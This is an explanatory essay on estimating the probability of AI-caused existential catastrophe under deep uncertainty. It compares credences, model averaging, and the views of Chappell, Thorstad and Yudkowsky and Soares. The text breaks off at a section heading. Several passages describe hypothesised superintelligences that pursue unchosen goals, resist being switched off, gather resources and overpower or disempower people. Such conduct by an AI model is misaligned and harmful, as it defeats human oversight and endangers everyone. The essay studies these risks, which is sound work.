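# Small Probabilities of AI Catastrophe Under Deep Uncertainty

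## What is being estimated, and what deep uncertainty means

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including permanent loss of control over its future. Some people think artificial intelligence could cause one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this idea back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines coming to dominate humanity, and follows it through Alan Turing in 1950 and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, in 1960.

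Modern accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases the worry on the claims that an AI could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. In an example that goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) takes over the Earth's resources, without malice, to build more computers. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often they cause catastrophes.

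Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 1%. Ruth has no settled view of how AI will develop. Most of the ways she can think of to estimate the danger give a probability near zero, but one gives 10%, and she is unwilling to put less than a tenth of her confidence on it. A tenth of 10% is 1%. Karl has read the arguments for catastrophe and thinks they fail. His 1% allows for the chance that he has made a mistake.

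Ruth and Karl would give the same answer on a survey form, but Ruth means that she can't rule catastrophe out, while Karl means that he has good reason to think it won't happen. Does ignorance like Ruth's warrant a probability that is small but not negligible? If so, what actions would that probability justify?

Both numbers are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in a claim, expressed as probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied credences to betting, as Cuzzolin (2021) explains in *Uncertainty measures*. You name a price for a bet, and an opponent then decides which side you take and for how much. If Ruth's credence is 1%, she should be willing to buy or sell, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. This test is awkward for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the $100.

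Ruth is mostly ignorant about AI timelines and alignment difficulty. AI timelines are a person's probabilities for when AI of a stated level of capability will arrive. Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and alignment difficulty is how hard this is for very capable systems. If superintelligence is centuries away, or if alignment turns out to be easy, most of the worry about this century goes away, though people could still misuse an AI that does exactly what they ask.

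### What a p(doom) leaves out

People who talk about AI risk often call their credence in an AI-caused existential catastrophe their "p(doom)", but the number doesn't mean much on its own.

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe needs a time horizon. Someone who thinks the risk is a steady 0.1% a year would put it at about 1% over ten years and about 7% over 75 years.

It also matters whether the estimate is conditional on someone building superintelligence. A person might think there is a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2040, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. Leaving aside other routes to catastrophe, her p(doom) by 2040 is 1%, but it is 10% if she assumes superintelligence is built. Two people who give estimates of 1% and 10% may therefore hold the same view.

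Kasirzadeh sets out two definitions of doom. The philosopher Toby Ord's covers human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Bostrom's concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" more broadly. If machines replaced people and went on to build something wonderful, that would be a catastrophe under Ord's definition but arguably not under Bostrom's.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an accumulative one, smaller harms from AI (disinformation, cyberattacks, economic disruption) pile up and weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Someone who pictures only sudden catastrophes will leave accumulative ones out of their estimate, probably without noticing.

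Estimates can also differ in which causes of catastrophe they cover. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell leans towards a probability of about 1% for an existential catastrophe this century, and finds anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable. His figure covers catastrophes from any source, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so it isn't directly comparable with a 1% estimate for AI alone.

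Kasirzadeh notes that people use "risk" to mean a bad event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. So one person can say that the risk from AI is low, meaning the probability of catastrophe, while another says that it is among the largest risks, meaning probability multiplied by severity, and both can be right.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Karl might fairly ask Ruth where her weights come from. Why a tenth on the gloomy estimate and not a hundredth?

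In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation (as with dice) or from past statistics (as with house fires). He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too unusual. His best example was an opinion about the future course of events, which would include a forecast about superintelligence.

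Cuzzolin illustrates the difference with roulette. A gambler at a fair wheel can't predict the next spin, but she knows how often each number comes up in the long run. Suppose she instead faces ten doors, each leading to a room with a different wheel and different odds. If she knew her chance of ending up behind each door, she could average over the wheels and face ordinary risk again. Otherwise, she is uncertain about which game she is playing. Ruth is similarly uncertain about which of several rival ways of estimating the danger from AI is right. This is called model uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty within one model.

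*Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) discusses an example from the economist David Schmeidler in which one coin has passed extensive tests for fairness and nobody knows anything about the other. A person might give both coins a 50% chance of landing heads, but she may not be equally willing to bet on them. Her two credences also differ in resilience, which is how little a credence would move in response to new evidence. Ten heads in a row should barely change her credence for the tested coin but should change it a lot for the other. Some theorists would rather give the untested coin a range, such as 45% to 55%, which is called an imprecise probability.

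Knight allowed for using numbers in cases like Ruth's. When only a single case is at issue, he wrote, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because a person turns her opinion into something like odds and treats it as she would any other odds. His reservation was that a person usually makes many judgments over a lifetime, and her errors partly cancel out. He made an exception for decisions with one's whole fortune or life at stake. Extinction seems to be that exception on the largest possible scale, since there are no other humanities across which the losses could average out. So on Knight's reasoning, if anything, Ruth can act on her 1% as she would on any other 1%, though this doesn't help her show that 1% is a good estimate.

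"Deep uncertainty" is a later and broader idea from policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, were looking for ways to plan decades ahead. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the right model of how the main driving forces relate to one another
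- the probability distributions for the key variables in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

This goes beyond Knight by including values and disagreement. Two ministers who confidently hold different forecasts face deep uncertainty when they have to make a decision together, even though neither feels uncertain.

Someone can be deeply uncertain in this sense and still have a full list of what might happen. "Radical uncertainty" is the usual name for the case where the list has gaps. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King made it the central concept of *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). King contrasts it with uncertainty that people can remove by looking something up or represent with a known probability distribution.

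In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the most advanced AI systems and stress the missing entries. They compare AI with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will damage patients' livers already knows what liver damage looks like and roughly how harmful it is, and lacks only the probability. With advanced AI, they argue, nobody has yet imagined many of the harms. This is a problem for ordinary probability theory, in which the probabilities of everything that could happen must add up to 1. An analyst can add an entry for "something nobody has thought of", but she has very little to base an estimate on.

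Uncertainty about AI timelines is mostly deep, not radical. Once someone defines the AI in question, the possible answers form a complete list: this year, next year and so on, or never. But there is no agreed model or probability distribution.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, shows how widely forecasts of AI timelines vary. In the latest large expert survey available to them, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labor, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116, 69 years later. Different framings of a question about the same milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar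 training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless think that some inputs, such as trends in computing power, help predict timelines.

The difficulty of alignment looks even more uncertain. Researchers have no agreed model of what goals a superintelligent system would end up with, and no track record with such systems from which to estimate probabilities. People also disagree about which outcomes would be good. These three problems meet every condition in Lempert and colleagues' definition of deep uncertainty. There is also radical uncertainty, because nobody has a complete list of the ways alignment could fail.

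Ruth can still state a probability. "Alignment works" and "alignment doesn't work" cover every possibility, and she can put a number on each. But she can't get the second number by adding up the ways alignment could fail, because she doesn't know them all. She doesn't know all the possible safeguards either, so the things she's missing could lower the risk as well as raise it.

### How small is "small"?

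People call both 1% and one in a million small probabilities. The probabilities in the table range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10^20. The last column gives the expected deaths from an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive, calculated by multiplying 8 billion by the probability.

| Probability | Like a fair coin landing heads this many times in a row | Like guessing one particular second out of | Expected deaths |
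|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 or 7 | under 2 minutes | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 17 minutes | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 12 days | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 66 | 3 trillion years | less than a billionth of one death |

Chappell thinks a global catastrophe might be roughly as likely to kill him as a car accident, a risk people take seriously enough to wear seatbelts. He trusts that any given nuclear reactor has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, but he still wants it to have safety engineers. He would want society to spend something on reducing global catastrophic risks unless it were confident that they were below about 1 in a million.

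Arguments that work at one end of this scale can fail at the other. One example is the argument that a terrible outcome deserves attention even if it's unlikely. At 1 in 100, this is ordinary prudence, the same reasoning that keeps sensible people off a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, and it only has to count people who are alive today. At 1 in 10^20, the argument fails unless the stakes are astronomically large, and then it faces the problem of Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger promises you an unimaginable reward if you hand over your wallet, and the minuscule chance of such an enormous payoff seems to compel the absurd choice of agreeing. Most people would refuse, but a good reason for refusing the stranger isn't automatically a good reason for ignoring a 1% chance of disaster.

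"I can't rule it out" is also a stronger argument against extremely low probabilities than against moderately low ones. If Ruth gives even one-thousandth of her confidence to the estimate of 10%, her total is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than one in a million. To get down to 1 in 10^20, she would need to be almost inconceivably sure that every high estimate is wrong. But showing that 1 in 10^20 is too low doesn't show that 1 in 100 is right, because 1 in 100 is eighteen orders of magnitude higher. Where her total falls between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 depends on how much weight she gives the high estimates, and Chappell admits that his own figures are "basically made-up numbers".

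### The four positions

Ruth holds the small-probability view, which says that uncertainty itself warrants a low but non-negligible credence in AI catastrophe, and that this credence should affect decisions. Karl is an AI skeptic, meaning he thinks there is positive reason to believe that dangerous AI is remote or that the arguments for catastrophe fail, so people may set the risk aside. Others refuse to give a probability because they think nobody knows enough for any particular number to mean anything. Those who hold the high-probability view think that if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions, catastrophe is likely, or at least its probability is far above a few percent.

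## The case for a small but non-negligible probability

Chappell's *X-Risk Agnosticism* is a defense of roughly Ruth's position. He isn't an expert on existential risk and hasn't looked very closely at the details, and he writes mainly for people in the same situation. Someone like that has several ways to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe this century:

- She can look at history. Humanity has never wiped itself out, which suggests that the risk in any one century is low.
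- She can look at the sky. Nobody has found signs of alien civilizations, and one explanation is that something (a "great filter") tends to destroy intelligent species before they spread across the galaxy.
- She can ask people who specialize in each danger. Many AI experts are very worried about AI.
- She can weigh up the arguments about each danger herself.

Chappell thinks all of these approaches are reasonable and doesn't know which is best, so he divides his credence among them. Some give disturbingly high answers, and he can't confidently rule those out, so the weighted average isn't tiny. This is how he arrives at his range of 0.1% to 5%. He is less attached to the exact numbers than to the conclusion that the risk isn't negligible. He can easily imagine someone persuading him to lower his estimate from 1% to 0.1%, but to make him dismiss the risk altogether, they would need an objection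 that applies to every approach that gives a high answer.

None of these methods is very good. The historical record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only a species that has survived can consult its record, and for nearly all of human history nobody had the technology to kill everyone. The great filter might be behind us if life rarely begins. AI is also a poor candidate for the filter, since machines that had destroyed their makers could still spread across the galaxy, and astronomers don't see them either. Chappell also mentions what happened to other hominids when a more intelligent competitor appeared, but unlike *Homo sapiens*, AI is designed to be useful to the species it might displace. Still, his argument only requires that the pessimistic methods be hard to rule out, and these problems, though serious, don't necessarily rule them out.

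Karl might reply that he has a strong argument for safety, and that it makes the probability far lower than 0.1%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is harder than it sounds. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, she is really giving the probability on the assumption that her argument is watertight. The full calculation has two parts:

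P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose Karl has an argument that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a billion, and he is 99% sure the argument is sound. If it turned out to be flawed, he would put the chance at 1 in 100. His overall probability is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. This is 100,000 times higher than the argument's own figure.

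Ord and his colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case because physicists had given very low probabilities that it would cause a catastrophe. In a talk that Reason covered in *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord roughly estimated how often scientific arguments fail, using the finding that high-impact journals retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their articles. The measure is crude, since many flawed papers are never retracted, but this rate is far higher than one in a billion.

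But the calculation also depends on the last term, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Karl can still argue that this is low. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with lotteries. Someone who thinks Bob will almost certainly lose might have misunderstood how the lottery works, or it might be fixed. But she has no more reason to think it's fixed in Bob's favor than in anyone else's, so the chance that she's mistaken doesn't make Bob more likely to win. When an argument fails, you go back to whatever you believed before you heard it. If Karl thought AI catastrophe was a one-in-a-million event before he had any argument, the chance of a mistake won't bring him anywhere near 1%. So Ord and his colleagues give Karl a reason not to trust extremely low probabilities, but Ruth still needs a reason to start from a higher one.

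### Superintelligence within five years

Chappell offers such a reason for AI in particular. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, sets out four premises:

1. Superintelligence is a matter of time. Nothing makes it impossible in principle, and we shouldn't assume that society or politics will prevent it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
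2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, without sudden jumps, people could credibly lose their power bit by bit.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction. A 1% chance that within a decade we build something we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count as one.

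He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions. The 1% here is the probability that superintelligence exists within five years, whereas in *X-Risk Agnosticism* it was the probability of a catastrophe from any source this century. If Ruth accepts the 1% figure and also thinks there's a 10% chance that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe, she gets a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from superintelligence built in those five years. Her figure for the whole century would be higher, because superintelligence could also arrive later.

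A commenter called fergusq rejects the first premise. He argues that the probability of superintelligence arriving in any particular decade should be far below 1% unless there is evidence to single that decade out. He doesn't count recent progress as evidence, because he thinks superintelligence needs something quite different from today's language models. As a historical example, he cites Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned readers against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do. Computing must have seemed to be moving very fast then, but ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer, came about a hundred years later, in 1945.

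Chappell thinks this confuses the claim that something will happen with the claim that it has a better than 1% chance of happening. Lovelace's contemporaries could have been 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle and still have left 1% for continued rapid progress. He also thinks that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade when AI has just surprised almost everyone, and when a fair number of experts believe it might be close, than in a decade picked at random. He finds it incredible to deny that the present would be among the 100 greatest breakthrough periods in computer science before superintelligence. He is presumably reasoning that if superintelligence comes out of one of 100 such periods, and we can't tell which, then each has about a 1% chance of being the one.

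David Mathers, another commenter, does a similar calculation over a longer period. He starts with a 25% chance of human-level AI in the next hundred years, which he allows may be way too high. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade. He divides this by five to be cautious about the coming decade, which leaves 0.5%. His chance for the next five years is therefore about a quarter of Chappell's 1%, even though he is asking about a less demanding kind of AI. Mathers and Chappell are broadly on the same side, so someone can admit to being uncertain without accepting "at least 1%".

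### Where the 1% comes from

Suppose Ruth now makes a more careful estimate using three models of how AI might go. She gives 90% of her credence to an optimistic model, in which the probability of catastrophe is 0.01%. She gives 9% to a pessimistic model, in which it is 5%, and 1% to a very pessimistic model, in which it is 50%. To get her overall probability, she multiplies each model's probability by her credence in that model and adds up the results.

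| Model | Ruth's credence | Probability of catastrophe in the model | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Worried | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Gloomy | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.959% |

So her overall probability is about 0.96%. More than half of it comes from the gloomy model, which she is 99% sure is wrong. The optimistic model, which she thinks is probably right, contributes less than a hundredth of it. If she learned that the optimistic model should have given one in a trillion instead of 0.01%, her total would fall only to 0.95%.

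This is why evidence for safety has less effect than people expect. If Karl convinced Ruth that the optimistic model is even safer than she thought, her total would barely change. To lower it substantially, he has to argue against the other two models. If he refuted the gloomy model and Ruth moved the 1% credence she gave it to the optimistic one, her total would fall to 0.46%, about half of what it was. Chappell claims this robustness for his own view, since refuting one reason for worry leaves the others in place.

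On the other hand, her total is very sensitive to how much credence she gives to the gloomy models:

| Optimistic | Worried | Gloomy | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.96% |
| 82% | 9% | 9% | 5.0% |
| a third | a third | a third | 18% |

The first three rows cover Chappell's whole range, and Ruth can reach either end of it while thinking that the optimistic model is probably right. If she took "spread your credence" to mean spreading it evenly, because she had no idea which model was right, she would end up at the 18% in the last row and no longer hold the small-probability view. Her 1% depends on a judgment that the gloomy model deserves much less credence than the optimistic one.

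Her overall probability also isn't very resilient, particularly to bad news. Suppose she learns something that is ten times more likely if the gloomy model is true than if either of the others is. Her credence in the gloomy model rises from 1% to about 9%, and her overall probability from 0.96% to 5.0%. If instead she learns something that is ten times less likely under the gloomy model, her overall probability falls only to 0.51%.

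Ruth averages over rival descriptions of the world, while Chappell averages over methods of estimation, such as asking experts or looking at history. If exactly one of Ruth's models is correct, the rules of probability require her to average in this way. Chappell's methods aren't mutually exclusive, and they can overlap, since some of the experts became worried by reading the same arguments that he would assess for himself. Averaging over methods is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can count the same consideration twice.

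### The humble cosmologist

If half of Ruth's total can come from a model she is 99% sure is wrong, it seems that any alarming story could contribute as much. The blogger titotal raises this objection in a draft essay, *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* (2024).

A journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist says he doesn't know, but the journalist insists on a number. The cosmologist can't rule this scenario out, so he says the probability is above 1 in 10^100, but that he has no idea of the order of magnitude. He gives a 1% chance that it lies between 1 in 10^100 and 1 in 10^99, a 1% chance that it lies between 1 in 10^99 and 1 in 10^98, and so on, up to a 1% chance that it lies between 10% and 100%.

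The journalist takes the average and prints the headline that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of simulation shutdown. The cosmologist is horrified, because his middle estimate was about 1 in 10^50. But the average is calculated correctly, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the top slice, where the risk is between 10% and 100%.

In a follow-up scenario, an inventor has built a device that would remove any danger of a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. On the journalist's figure, the cosmologist should switch it on, because the device's risk is less than a quarter of the 1 in 230 risk it would remove. Titotal would not switch it on. He also points out that the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid this century is about 1 in a million, which scientists know because they can study asteroids. The estimated shutdown risk is thousands of times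 higher only because nobody can study it. He worries that the same reasoning could give the same result for ghosts or psychic mind control.

Most people who replied to titotal's essay thought that the averaging was fine but the cosmologist's starting numbers were bad. One of them, harfe, suspects that the cosmologist never really believed there was a 1% chance of living in a world where the danger is above 10%. Will Howard points out that the cosmologist wanted to express total ignorance but had to choose a lowest possible value, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. The average would have been 4.3% if he had chosen 1 in 10^10, and 0.043% if he had chosen 1 in 10^1000. A standard statistical way of representing ignorance about an unknown probability would have given him 50%.

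It is hard to justify a probability of 1% from ignorance alone, because the same ignorance can lead to 0.043%, 0.43%, 4.3% or 50%, depending on how the cosmologist expresses it. Howard thinks that most claims about what the universe might be like, such as that it rides on the back of a giant turtle, should start with a probability near zero. A specific argument can then raise the probability, but there's no agreed way to work out how far a clever argument should raise it, as there is for a series of coin tosses. He also notes that people who guess at very small probabilities will tend to guess too high, because an estimate can't go below zero. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate can be far too high but at most one in a million too low.

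Owen Cotton-Barratt would rewrite the headline, which made it sound as though someone had measured a 1 in 230 risk. It would be more accurate to report that an expert thinks there's a 1% chance that we live in a world where the risk is high. That headline gives people a reason to find out whether we do live in such a world, and perhaps whether the expert considered the 1% carefully or made it up on the spot. Ruth could describe her own view in the same way. She thinks that the world is probably quite safe but might be very dangerous, not that it has a 0.96% chance of catastrophe built into it.

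### What earns a story its weight

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally to the habit of answering criticism of a dramatic claim about the future by giving the claim a modest probability, without new evidence, and then arguing that a modest probability is enough.

He mainly argues against the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He compares it with a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give the time of carols a probability below 1 in 10^100. Most detailed stories about the distant future must get tiny probabilities, because countless such stories are incompatible with one another and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So a tiny probability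 is the default, and anyone who gives a story 1% needs an argument for it.

Thorstad was responding to *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025), which argues that if someone gives just 1% credence to a model on which the stakes are enormous, the expected stakes are high, however many reassuring models share the other 99%, unless an equally credible possibility pointing the other way cancels it out. In his replies to Thorstad, Chappell says that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove that any particular model deserves 1%. He accepts that people can give a claim a vanishingly small probability when they sincerely think it deserves one, which is how he deals with Pascal's mugger. But he doesn't accept that Thorstad's starting point is the default, because people disagree about what is implausible before the arguments begin, and he thinks it's unfair to treat your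 own view as correct until someone else proves otherwise.

Mathers, commenting on Thorstad's post, argues that the time of perils deserves more weight than the time of carols. The time of perils is much less specific, so it could come true in many more ways. People have actually argued for part of it, that risk is high today. People also want to avoid disasters and will probably continue to, while nobody has a lasting desire to force carols on everyone.

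"An AI causes an existential catastrophe" covers a very wide range of events, so it has fewer rival hypotheses than a story about carols. Some of the world's largest companies say they are trying to build human-level AI or better, and well-known scientists in the field think they might succeed and that it could be dangerous. There is no comparable evidence for ghosts. Building such a machine also wouldn't break any known law of physics.

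The appeal to scientists is the most contested part of this case. Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Mathers on Chappell's argument, thinks the same appeal would support too many other claims. About 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including many professors and scientists, but few outsiders conclude that they should give it a 1% chance of being the correct theory of the cosmos. She thinks people should defer to communities with a real scientific method, such as climate scientists, and doubts that forecasters of near-term superintelligence are one. Mathers replies that religious and supernatural claims conflict with a scientific picture of the world in a way that advanced AI doesn't, though he agrees it's hard to tell how much deference AI experts deserve.

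Bouchard also objects that nobody can test these numbers. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 2% chance in the next decade and another gives it 0.002%. If the decade passes without it, the first person will have given that outcome a 98% chance and the second 99.998%. These differ by a factor of only 1.02, so the result barely favors the second estimate. Bouchard is right about this, and so neither person can earn trust through a track record on this question. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how fast AI is improving and how today's systems behave.

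Ruth shouldn't give something a 1% probability just because she can't rule it out. She needs reasons to take the pessimistic models more seriously than the giant turtle. She has some for AI, but they aren't precise enough for her to decide whether to give such a model 1% of her credence or 0.1%.

### Why not a high probability?

So far the objections have come from people who think Ruth's number is too high, but those who hold the high-probability view think it is far too low.

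The best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI risk long before most of the field existed. They start from the fact that engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well, instead of writing the system line by line. Nobody understands what most of those numbers do. Training selects for good behavior during training, and many different goals could produce that behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who ate energy-rich food, and it produced people who like sweet tastes and invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect that a superintelligence would likewise end up wanting strange things that nobody chose.

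Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very few of the things a superintelligence might want would be best achieved by keeping people alive and in charge. As in Bostrom's argument, it would have reason to gather resources and to stay switched on. They think people would lose a conflict with it, though they don't claim to know how, just as a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. Finally, engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail, but the first failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone who might have learned from it.

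On this view, uncertainty makes things worse. Ruth spreads her credence over ways of estimating the danger, most of which give low answers, while Yudkowsky and Soares spread theirs over the goals a superintelligence might have, most of which are bad for people. If you don't know which goals it will have, you should expect bad ones. As in the cosmologist's problem, the same ignorance gives a low or a high number depending on what you spread it over. The usual reply is that companies don't pick an AI's goals at random. They train on human writing and reward helpful behavior, which might make acceptable goals much more likely than their share of all possible goals would suggest.

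The claim also applies only if someone builds superintelligence with something like present methods. A person who accepted a 95% chance of catastrophe in that case, but saw only a 10% chance of anyone building superintelligence this century, would put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 9.5%. A person who arrived at Ruth's 1% instead would have to be much more doubtful that superintelligence will arrive, or much less convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares.

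A shorter version of the challenge came up when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith circulated a draft report with a step-by-step estimate of about 5% by 2070. A commenter pointed out that this made Carlsmith about 95% confident that there would be no such catastrophe, and thought it an awful lot of confidence to have. People tend to hear a low probability of disaster as modest and a high one as extreme, but a low probability of disaster is a high probability of safety. The commenter also asked what evidence would convince Carlsmith. If catastrophe really is coming, a long and careful study of the question shouldn't end with 95% confidence that it isn't. In the commenter's view, uncertainty is no argument for optimism. (Treating it as one is sometimes called the safe uncertainty fallacy.)

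Being 95% sure that something won't happen isn't always a bold claim. In the commenter's own example, if an urn contains balls of seventeen colors, you can be confident that the next one won't be magenta. So the dispute is about whether an AI catastrophe is one specific outcome among many, like the magenta ball, or what we should expect unless something goes unusually right. Ruth's uncertainty doesn't settle that, so she can't defend her 1% by calling it cautious.

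The commenter also complained that writers on AI risk tend to publish the lowest number that serves their purpose. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 20% might write "at least 1%", because it's easier to defend and is enough to show that the problem matters. Readers then conclude that the risk is about 1%. Chappell's argument is easy to misread in the same way. The "at least 1%" in his first premise is a minimum, and all four premises are compatible with a much higher figure. Ruth therefore needs separate reasons for keeping her number low.

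### Doubts about the high estimates

One reason to keep the probability small is that the arguments for catastrophe aren't a random sample. For many years a small group of clever people, most of them already worried, has looked for the best arguments that AI will be disastrous, while hardly anyone has spent a career looking for the best arguments that it won't. People who find the arguments convincing join the field, and the rest work on something else. Carlsmith, replying to a commenter, mentions strong selection effects of this kind among AI safety researchers.

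How much Ruth should learn from a convincing argument depends on how easily people could have produced it if it were wrong. Suppose she starts at 1%, and that if catastrophe were coming, there would be a 90% chance that somebody had produced an argument as good as the one in front of her. If there were only a 3% chance of such an argument existing in a safe world, reading it should take her from 1% to about 23%. But if clever and motivated people could come up with something equally persuasive in 30% of safe worlds, it should take her only to about 3%.

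*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) reports at least six distinct arguments for concern among people at an AI safety gathering, though its author had assumed they were worried for roughly the same reason. A person could believe any one of these arguments without believing the others. That could mean the conclusion is robust, since refuting one argument leaves at least five. It could also mean that many people settled on the conclusion first and then looked for arguments to support it. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at how good each argument is, as well as how many there are.

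The arguments are also open to doubt because they are long and use concepts that don't fit the world very well. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so people reason about one with words like "goal", "power" and "control", which they learned from dealing with humans and animals. A word can be accurate enough for each step of an argument and still change meaning between the first step and the last.

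"Disempowerment", which Chappell uses in his third and fourth premises, is a good example. A critic of *the argument for near term human disempowerment through ai* points out that the word covers at least two very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but are rich by today's standards and well treated. In the other, AIs keep people in permanent poverty and oppression. The critic thinks that the first is more or less what will happen by default, and that it's fine. He considers the second much worse and less likely. Someone could give good evidence that AI will disempower people in the first sense, and readers could come away believing that they had shown the second. (Others would call the first a catastrophe too, if people could never regain control of their future.)

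Neither doubt is evidence that AI is safe. Concepts that fit badly can lead people to miss real dangers as well as imagine false ones, and people with a financial interest in AI have reasons to look for comforting arguments. Both doubts are reasons for Ruth to trust the case for catastrophe less, and so to stay closer to the probability she had in mind before she heard it. That supports a low probability only if she started with one. Someone who first compares AI with a new and more intelligent species will start with a higher probability and, with the same doubts, end with a higher one.

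To keep her overall probability of catastrophe below 5%, Ruth has to keep her credence in the gloomy model under about 9%. If she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's case has even a one in five chance of being broadly right, her overall probability is above 10%, and she no longer holds the small-probability view.

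## The case for AI skepticism

The arguments for catastrophe that Karl rejects could fail in several places, and people called AI skeptics usually make at least one of these claims:

- Superintelligence is centuries away, or impossible.
- A very capable AI wouldn't be dangerous.
- AI could become dangerous, but society would adapt in time.
- The harms AI already causes deserve the attention.

None of these claims implies any of the others. Someone can expect superintelligence within ten years and think it will be easy to control. Someone else can think superintelligence would kill everyone but expect nobody to build it for 500 years. The claim about present harms isn't about probability, since a person could put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still prefer to work on biased hiring software.

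People often conflate two skeptical claims, though either could be true without the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told a newspaper in 2024 that AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity and that focusing on this possibility takes attention away from more important things.

The skeptics' opponents did much to popularize the label. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) dates his own use of "AGI risk skepticism" to 2014 and "AI risk denier" to 2015. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people.) The doubts are older than the label, and he cites a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence whose members doubted that computers would soon design ever more intelligent computers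 and escape human control.

Yampolskiy is an AI safety researcher who criticizes the views he catalogues. He compares skeptics to people who deny climate change and attributes their views to bias, financial interest and not having read the literature. His list of 35 objections includes "Superintelligence is impossible" and "Let the smarter beings win", the second of which doesn't dispute the danger. A second survey with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), sorts objections by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the skeptics are wrong. It also reserves "skeptic" for someone who accepts that AI poses some risk, doubts its extent and wants more research.

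### Is superintelligence remote?

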